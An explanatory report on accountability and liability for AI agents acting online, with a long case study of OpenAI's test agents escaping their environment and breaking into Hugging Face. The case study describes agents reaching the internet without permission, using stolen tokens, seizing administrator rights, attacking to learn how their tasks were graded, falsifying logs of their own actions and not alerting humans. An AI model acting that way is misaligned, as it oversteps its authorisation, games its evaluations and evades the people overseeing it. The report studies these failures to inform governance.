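# Accountability for autonomous AI agents that act online

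## What would it mean for an AI agent to be answerable?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on outside systems without a person approving each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with software tools that let it search the web, edit files, run programs, send messages or make payments. An agent with a browser and a stored payment card can compare shops for running shoes, choose a pair and buy it, rather than just recommend one as a chatbot would. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication for online retail, reported in February that agents were already moving from answering questions to taking actions such as checkout.

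There is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence towards a goal that a user has set. The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to choose its own route to the goal. An agent that can only read a customer database has a small action-space even if it plans every search itself, while one that can also change records can do damage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that people set the goal but the agent works out the means, so its actions can surprise the person who started it.

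A virtual environment is any computer-run setting in which an agent can act, such as a website, code repository, online market, game or virtual world. Code repositories, where programmers store software and edit it together, have already had to deal with agents their maintainers don't know. Early in 2026, an agent using the account crabby-rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The maintainers rejected it under an existing rule. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, had no suitable rule, and a proposal to add one was closed without being adopted. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares the policies of six open-source projects, found that only two address agents that act on their own. The other four make "the contributor" responsible and don't specify what happens when there is no human contributor.

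An agent's actions can involve four parties. The developer is the company or person that built the AI model the agent uses, and the operator is the company or person that runs the agent. The user is the person who instructs the agent, if that is someone other than the operator. The platform is whoever runs the virtual environment in which the agent acts. When a customer buys shoes through a shopping assistant, the customer is the user, the firm that offers the assistant is the operator, the AI company whose model it uses is the developer, and the shop is the platform. One company can fill several of these roles, and a hobbyist who runs an agent for private purposes is an operator with no separate user. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider" and the operator its "deployer".

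Each party knows something that the others do not. According to Reed and colleagues, developers understand how their models tend to fail but cannot tell how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less expert. The people who deploy it know their own purposes best but may never hear of defects found further up the supply chain. Commercial confidentiality prevents the parties from sharing some of this knowledge, and some risks appear only when the components run together. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page documents a survey of thirty agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Most of them ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families with other software layered on top. The Index's researchers concluded that no single entity in such a chain bears clear responsibility.

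### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition applies well to other settings. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. For conduct online, the forum can also be a platform with the power to close an account.

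This definition is narrower than everyday usage. A company that publishes a frank report on its agent's misconduct has been transparent, but it has given an account in Bovens's sense only if it was obliged to report and somebody can question the report and act on the answers. The forum need not punish anyone, since the possibility of consequences is enough to distinguish an account from a voluntary statement. Accountability also concerns past conduct, so limits on what an agent can access are a form of control instead, although people who expect to answer for their conduct often adjust it in advance.

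An AI agent cannot take the actor's place in this relationship. It can produce an explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's account of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth. It also cannot face consequences in any ordinary sense, because it owns nothing a court could seize, has no liberty to lose, and cannot be sued unless legislators make AI systems legal persons. Calling an agent answerable therefore means that some person or organisation has to answer for what it does.

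Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an accountable party, who steps forward to answer for the harm, from a liable party, who steps forward to compensate the victim. The same party is often both, but can be one without the other. Under strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, a company may owe money for an accident that it could not have prevented. The head of an agency may have to explain a failure to parliament without owing anyone money.

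Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), ties it to control, arguing that a person is responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. Accountability can require less. A minister may have to answer for a mistake by an official she has never met, and this works because parliament knows whom to summon.

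### Why agents strain the relationship

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited these barriers in 2022 for systems that learn from data. All four apply to AI agents, and the problem of many hands has become considerably greater.

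"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that outsiders cannot tell whose decision led to the harm. Bovens describes how a single organisation can be held to account as a whole, which avoids having to work out which official did what. But the people behind an AI agent are usually spread across several organisations, so a court or regulator still has to choose which one to hold to account. That choice is harder when agents trigger one another's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, considers whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the person whose request triggered the behaviour, or the organisation that deployed it, but does not settle the question.

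Nissenbaum's second barrier is treating bugs as a natural hazard of software for which nobody is to blame. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some rate of error is part of how the systems work. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time, whose makers can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. An operator whose agent deletes a stranger's files could make the same excuse. But somebody decided that the error rate was acceptable for that use, and others can question that decision.

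People make the computer a scapegoat when they find a mechanical cause and stop looking for a human one. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Describing machines as "rogue" encourages this habit. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *The Times* reported in July 2026 that a "rogue AI agent" had hacked a rival platform "by itself". The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. The software industry claims strong property rights in its products but disclaims responsibility for them in licences and terms of service. Some firms also invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

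These barriers make it hard to identify who is responsible. Matthias made the more radical claim that for some machines no one is responsible. In his account of ordinary machines, the manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and the operating manual in effect hands control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by using the device as described. If the device departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible again. A machine that learns while it runs does not fit this division, because no manual can list in advance what it will do.

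Matthias's example is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The building's operator never ordered the delay either. Matthias thought software agents made the problem worse, since they act outside the "observation horizon" of their creators, who may learn of a fault only much later. He thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face what he called a responsibility gap.

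*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the argument for today's agents. Neither the developer nor the user who prompted the agent can predict what it will do, because it may make errors, pursue goals that diverge from the user's, or treat text planted by a third party as an instruction (prompt injection).

The usual reply is that somebody chose to run the system. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that organisations decide whether to deploy an AI system, how much authority to give it, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that once an organisation lets an agent act without prior human review, legal duties should follow from that choice. Matthias came close to conceding this in a footnote, where he allowed that the elevator company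 might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of the dangers, but he set this aside as "a different point". It is arguably the main point for accountability, because an operator may be unable to say why its agent took a particular step but can still say why it gave the agent a payment card, what testing it did first and who was watching.

Reed and colleagues note that the law does not make people absolutely responsible for the agents they appoint or the machines they use. Responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. If an agent causes a kind of harm that no reasonable operator would have expected, blame may well be inappropriate, and so may any liability based on fault. The operator still has a duty to explain, because a court cannot decide whether the harm was foreseeable until the operator has disclosed what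 it knew. The responsibility gap is therefore a more serious problem for blame than for accountability.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants still treated developers as a cause of harm even when they gave the AI a leading causal role. Adding a developer to the story lowered their causal ratings of the human user and left those of the AI largely unchanged. This suggests that people do not excuse humans merely because a machine acted. The results do not refute Matthias, because his puzzle concerns developers who did nothing wrong, and the developers in these comparisons had either ignored safety evaluations for profit or never carried them out.

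### Five steps from harm to remedy

Bovens divides giving an account into three stages: the actor informs the forum, the two debate, and the forum judges. This assumes that the forum knows who the actor is and that the actor knows what happened. Neither assumption is safe with AI agents, so it helps to break the process into five steps.

To hold an AI agent answerable, people first need to identify its operator. A website may see only an account name or a stream of requests, and just one of the thirty products in the AI Agent Index signed its requests cryptographically. People also need a record of the agent's conduct made while it acts, because its own explanation afterwards is poor evidence. Finally, someone has to report the harm. An operator may not notice what its agent has done on someone else's system, and a victim may not realise that an agent was involved.

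Next, a forum has to judge the conduct, which includes deciding what caused the harm. Names and logs are not enough to establish the cause. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents, builds on existing ideas for agent identifiers, activity logs and registries, and adds a method for tracing an outcome back through the recorded actions. The fifth step is a remedy, which may be compensation, repair of the damage or a restriction on the operator. Failure at an early step usually undermines the later ones. For example, a complete log is of little use to a victim who cannot find out who holds it.

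The main mechanisms on offer serve different steps.

| Mechanism | Step it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Agent credentials | Identify: a cryptographically signed statement shows who operates an agent and what it may do. |
| Registries | Identify: a maintained list links agents to the persons who answer for them. |
| Audit trails | Record: a time-ordered log preserves what an agent was told, did and caused. |
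| Incident reporting | Report: a duty to notify brings the harm to victims and authorities. |
| Liability law | Judge: legal standards determine who must pay or bear a penalty. |
| Insurance | Remedy: a policy provides money for compensation. |
| Operator licensing | Remedy: an authority can suspend or withdraw permission to run agents. |

An authority can also use licensing before anything has gone wrong, by refusing a licence to an operator who cannot keep records or pay for damage. In Bovens's terms, this is control. Licensing becomes accountability when the authority can call in the licence holder, ask what happened and take the licence away.

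## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the computers that run Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. It was both the developer and the operator, because it had built the models and ran the agents. Its own staff set the agents' tasks, so there was no separate user. Hugging Face was the platform. The two companies did not work out whose agents they were until a week after the intrusion ended, although this should have been an easy case for accountability, with a single company behind the agents and a technically expert victim.

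The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI disabled some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was a research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards.

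### From a missing file to a break-in

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The starting dates of two training runs come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which cites a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The "package server" is an internal system from which OpenAI's agents could install software.

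| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | OpenAI starts a training run for an experimental model. |
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the package server. It fails, but leaves a file there. |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents soon find such notes and add their own. |
| 13 May | An agent looking for the same file uses a stranger's Hugging Face access token. |
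| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Others use strangers' tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. |
| 11 June | OpenAI starts training the highly persistent model. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package server. |
| 4–7 July | Agent activity brings the server down. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
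| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face shuts them out on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names itself as the source. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside researchers publish separate reports. |

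The incident began with ordinary mistakes in setting up tasks. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It kept looking for a workaround. Four days later, a different agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in case another agent had the file. Notes like this grew into a message board that OpenAI had not planned.

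OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage in July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They closed the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the server software. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' communication was, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

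This history matters for the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Perhaps nobody could have predicted in April that agents would organise themselves through a package server, but by 7 July people at OpenAI had seen agents do so, reach the internet without permission and take over an internal system. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

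During the intrusion, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a customer's account at a storage company that OpenAI has not named. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on 11 July.

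### How each company found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the compromise. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours.

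From this, Hugging Face learned what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched, but not who they were. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. The main model involved turned out to be an unreleased one running inside the company that had built it.

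OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July by its own account, or on 16 July in Willison's timeline, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's research systems, where agents were still gaining unauthorized access. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that day, without knowing that the alert was connected to Hugging Face.

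The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at the unnamed storage company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder it was investigating had taken them. OpenAI discovered its own role when Hugging Face told it that the investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server.

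OpenAI has said that the activity that triggered the 19 July alert played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have gone off. Hugging Face had the server's network name and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, but the connection came from a round of phone calls to get stolen credentials cancelled. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

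### What the agents' transcripts showed

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them around $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

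OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the message board (1,206, according to CPO Magazine), and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier assumption had been that one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the participants ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

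The count of 700 is best read as an estimate of how widely participation spread, because it depends on an AI system's judgement. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol search them all. It looked for agents that attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. The total therefore includes agents that only did preparatory work. The researchers checked samples by hand and found the AI's analysis unreliable in places. They also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have misrepresented the attack because it had taken part in it, although they noticed no case of this.

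The transcripts covered most of the messages on the board. When the researchers picked 100 at random, they could trace 93 to the exact actions that posted them.

Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how ExploitGym graded its tasks. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

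The transcripts also show that the agents' instructions were clear and that many agents recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents acted on ethical objections. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

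Wijk and colleagues found no attempt to warn a human. Their automated search returned ten passages, and they judged that an agent was really considering a warning in between three and six of them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case to general readers, counts three. In some of these passages the agent treated reporting as outside its task, and in others it saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few agents instead raised concerns on the message board, where only other agents would read them. The search could have missed an attempt, and a small part of the agents' activity is missing from the records, but frequent attempts would almost certainly have shown up.

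### When the agents first used Hugging Face

The break-in dates from 11 July, but OpenAI's agents had been using Hugging Face without permission since at least 13 May. On that day, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run guessed that the file it needed had come from Hugging Face. It searched the site, then tried to get the file with a user's access token (a string that works much like a password) that was already exposed on the internet. The agent had been given internet access for its task, so it had not escaped, but it had no permission to use the token.

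OpenAI's report is not entirely consistent about these early weeks. The main text describes the 13 May search, but the list of key events at the end omits it and has no Hugging Face entry until 26 May. That day, agents found six more exposed tokens, created a repository and set up a small web application on Hugging Face's hosting service. The same list records an agent writing an unexpected file to the package server on 20 April, more than two weeks before the main account begins. Willison's timeline, based on the talk of 5 August, includes no activity on Hugging Face before July.

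OpenAI says that the events of 26 May took place in an unrelated research project and that it has no evidence linking them to the July intrusion. It may well be right that they played no part in the break-in. But for the people whose tokens the agents used, the unauthorised use began in May, whether or not it led to the intrusion. The outside researchers could not determine whether the events were linked, because OpenAI had limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July.

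Others have since found traces that OpenAI had not disclosed, so its account of where its agents had been was incomplete even after a long investigation. *The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Reuters report that the agents had used more than ten further websites to communicate, according to six sets of independent investigators. One of the investigators, Andrew Yoon of the Californian nonprofit CivAI, counted 18 such sites between May and July.

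### Who cleaned up

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing many others as a precaution. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also asked its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which passed some of the work on to people who had no part in the incident. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

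OpenAI had to repair its own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The company then rebuilt the affected infrastructure, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help and, on 25 July, stopped all use of the research model. It also arranged for files that agents had left at the storage company to be removed, and worked with JFrog on patches for the flaws the agents had found.

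Each company repaired its own systems. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's technical report gives the cost of the repairs, and OpenAI's report mentions no payment to Hugging Face or to the people whose accounts its agents used.

### How the five steps went

The weakest step was identifying the operator. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions and a skilled security team, but on 16 July it could not say who was operating the agents. OpenAI identified itself four days later, after a request about credentials, and told the public the next day. Hugging Face might have searched for much longer if the operator had been less forthcoming or had not been watching its own systems.

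The records were much better. Hugging Face had logged what the agents did on its systems, and OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning. But each company held only its own part, and nobody could combine them until both knew they were investigating the same event. Such records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though these were small, obvious trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader rather than people.

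Each company reported quickly once it understood that it had something to report. Hugging Face went public three days after shutting the agents out. The earlier failure was inside OpenAI, where no one stopped the tests in response to the observations made in May and June.

No independent body judged OpenAI's conduct during these months. The outside researchers came closest, but OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned reforms were adequate. They also acknowledged that, when drafting, they took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. They could ask questions and publish their findings, but could not compel an answer or impose a penalty, so they were not a forum in Bovens's full sense. That role falls to the courts and authorities involved in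 the lawsuits and investigations that followed.

In response, OpenAI withdrew the research model, tightened its test environment and promised clearer rules on when staff must halt an experiment. It chose these measures itself, and they do more to prevent future incidents than to remedy this one.

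## Who is legally liable for an agent's conduct today?

Only a legal person can be liable, meaning a human being, a company or another body that can own property, owe duties and appear in court. AI agents are not legal persons, so a victim has to connect what an agent did to a person or organisation that is. Solicitors Journal, a magazine for British lawyers, found no court decision directly about agentic AI. In earlier cases about software, common-law courts have generally focused on whoever designed, deployed, authorised or benefited from it.

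Claimants have four main ways to hold a person or company liable for an agent's conduct. They can argue that the agent spoke or made a contract on its operator's behalf, that someone was careless, that the agent was a defective product, or that someone broke an anti-hacking law.

### Statements and contracts

The best-known case concerns a simple chatbot. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

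Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as the security expert Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026). The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but no court has been eager to adopt Air Canada's argument.

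A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both arguments and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He adds that if companies could disown what their AI tells people, they would have a reason to replace human staff, whose mistakes they must pay for, with AI.

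Contracts follow a similar pattern. In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has enacted. It allows "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A customer whose shopping agent orders running shoes therefore cannot escape the purchase just because no human saw the order. The section does not settle whether the buyer is the customer or the firm that runs the shopping assistant, or what happens if the agent ignores its instructions and orders forty pairs. Another section lets people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's machine, but a person whose own agent makes a mistake has to rely on the general law of mistake.

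Contract law can hold a company to automated trades even when a fault in its own systems caused them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a failure in the systems of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority asked what its programmer had known when writing the software. That test works for a trading program that follows fixed rules, but it is much less helpful for an agent built on a language model, because no programmer wrote down the decision that went wrong.

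### Negligence

If an agent damages someone else's server, the server's owner usually has no contract with anyone who built or runs the agent, and will probably have to sue for negligence. The owner must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable loss.

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that isolating a test system would cost $50,000 and prevent a 2% chance of a $10 million break-in. The expected loss is $200,000, so skipping the precaution would be negligent. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and the formula can be hard to apply to AI agents. An operator may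 have no sound basis for estimating P when the agent chooses its own methods and behaves differently between runs. Solicitors Journal raises the question of what reasonable care could mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot predict.

An agent's unpredictability can make liability harder to establish, but courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events. An operator that gives an agent hacking tools and a possible path to the internet can foresee an intrusion without knowing which website the agent will choose. An operator can also take reasonable care without predicting the agent's next step, by limiting what the agent can reach and monitoring what it does.

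On this reasoning, foreseeability would be fairly easy to show in a claim over the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, its staff already knew how its agents had misbehaved. A claim over the agents' first use of a stranger's access token, in May, would be harder because OpenAI had received fewer warnings by then.

Even when foreseeability is settled, a negligence claim can still fail because of the evidence it needs or the type of loss involved. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that negligence is an "impossible burden" for victims because the choices they need to question were made inside a few laboratories. "Impossible" is too strong, since litigants can demand documents from each other, but a small claimant may not be able to afford the experts needed to interpret them. Courts in England and the United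 States also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury or damage to property. The hours a programmer spends undoing an agent's work may count as this kind of loss.

Employers avoid many of these arguments when a human worker causes harm, because vicarious liability makes them pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, addressed whether this doctrine could extend to AI in a non-binding statement in July 2026. According to Solicitors Journal, it concluded that the doctrine is difficult to apply directly, because an AI system is not a person who can commit a wrong. An employer may still be vicariously liable if a human employee uses AI carelessly. Like the Taskforce's statement, a discussion paper that Singapore's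 IMDA published in May broadly concluded that contract and negligence can deal with many cases involving AI but need some adaptation.

### Product liability

Under product liability, claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, however careful the manufacturer was. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products.

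The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of its ability to keep learning after release. This largely answers Matthias's puzzle about the elevator that adapts to its building, since the manufacturer cannot escape liability merely by showing that the machine changed after it left the factory. But manufacturers are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that member states can remove and that AI developers will probably use often.

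The directive's evidence rules address the complaint that victims cannot see inside a developer's laboratory:

- A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
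- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but they still shift the risk of an unexplained failure towards the company best placed to explain it. This matters a great deal for systems that even their developers understand poorly.

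But the directive covers only some victims and some kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, so a company cannot use it to recover losses when an agent damages its systems. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss and invasion of privacy are not enough on their own. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for harm the product causes.

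The directive also places liability on manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. A business that only runs an agent it bought is normally not liable under the directive, unless it has substantially modified the product. If one company builds an agent from another company's model, both can be liable to the victim, and a contract between them cannot reduce what the victim may claim.

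The directive would not cover the Hugging Face break-in even if it had happened in Europe a year later. The main victim was a company, its systems were professional property, and OpenAI had never put its research model on the market.

For harm the directive does not cover, Europeans must rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaching the AI Act. These fines may deter developers, but they do not compensate people who are harmed. According to Solicitors Journal, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

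### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

In the United States, the law that seems to fit a break-in most naturally is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes hacking a crime. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that reports of the Hugging Face incident would read like an indictment that included a confession if the words "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why the substitution fails in court. Federal prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised, but no human at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

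The agents' reasoning does not fill this gap. Many acknowledged in writing that the attack was out of bounds, which would be damning evidence against a human. But the law requires a legal person's state of mind, and the agents' recorded thoughts are not OpenAI's in any established legal sense. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the US Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for these incidents.

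Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees. He argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave this way, and that later companies act knowingly. The argument has some force, but it stretches the word "knowingly", because a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that its own agent is breaking into a particular computer now. Criminal lawyers usually call consciously accepting a risk recklessness, and the CFAA's provisions on unauthorised access require more than recklessness. The Act also lets some victims sue for damages, but only if the defendant has violated it, so these suits face the same problem.

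### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It rules out the argument that Air Canada tried. It also stops a company from treating an agent's decision as an independent event that breaks the link between the company's conduct and the damage, as a crime by an unrelated stranger might.

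Under AB 316, a claimant must still bring a claim under existing law and prove every part of it, which in a negligence case means duty, carelessness, causation and loss. The defendant can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly or wholly to blame.

Courts will have to distinguish the argument that the agent acted by itself, which is not a defence, from the argument that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do, which may still defeat the claim. The statute also does not remove the need to prove a state of mind where another law requires one. If a hacking law requires knowledge, the claimant has to prove it, and the defendant can dispute it without mentioning the agent's autonomy.

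### An agent with two companies' worth of defendants

OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those roles were separate in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said that no harm had resulted.

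The institute was the operator and Anthropic the developer. The maintainer had no contract with either for the test. There is probably no negligence claim without damage, because English law does not compensate people for carelessness that hurt nobody. The time the maintainer spent dealing with the fake accounts would probably count as purely financial loss.

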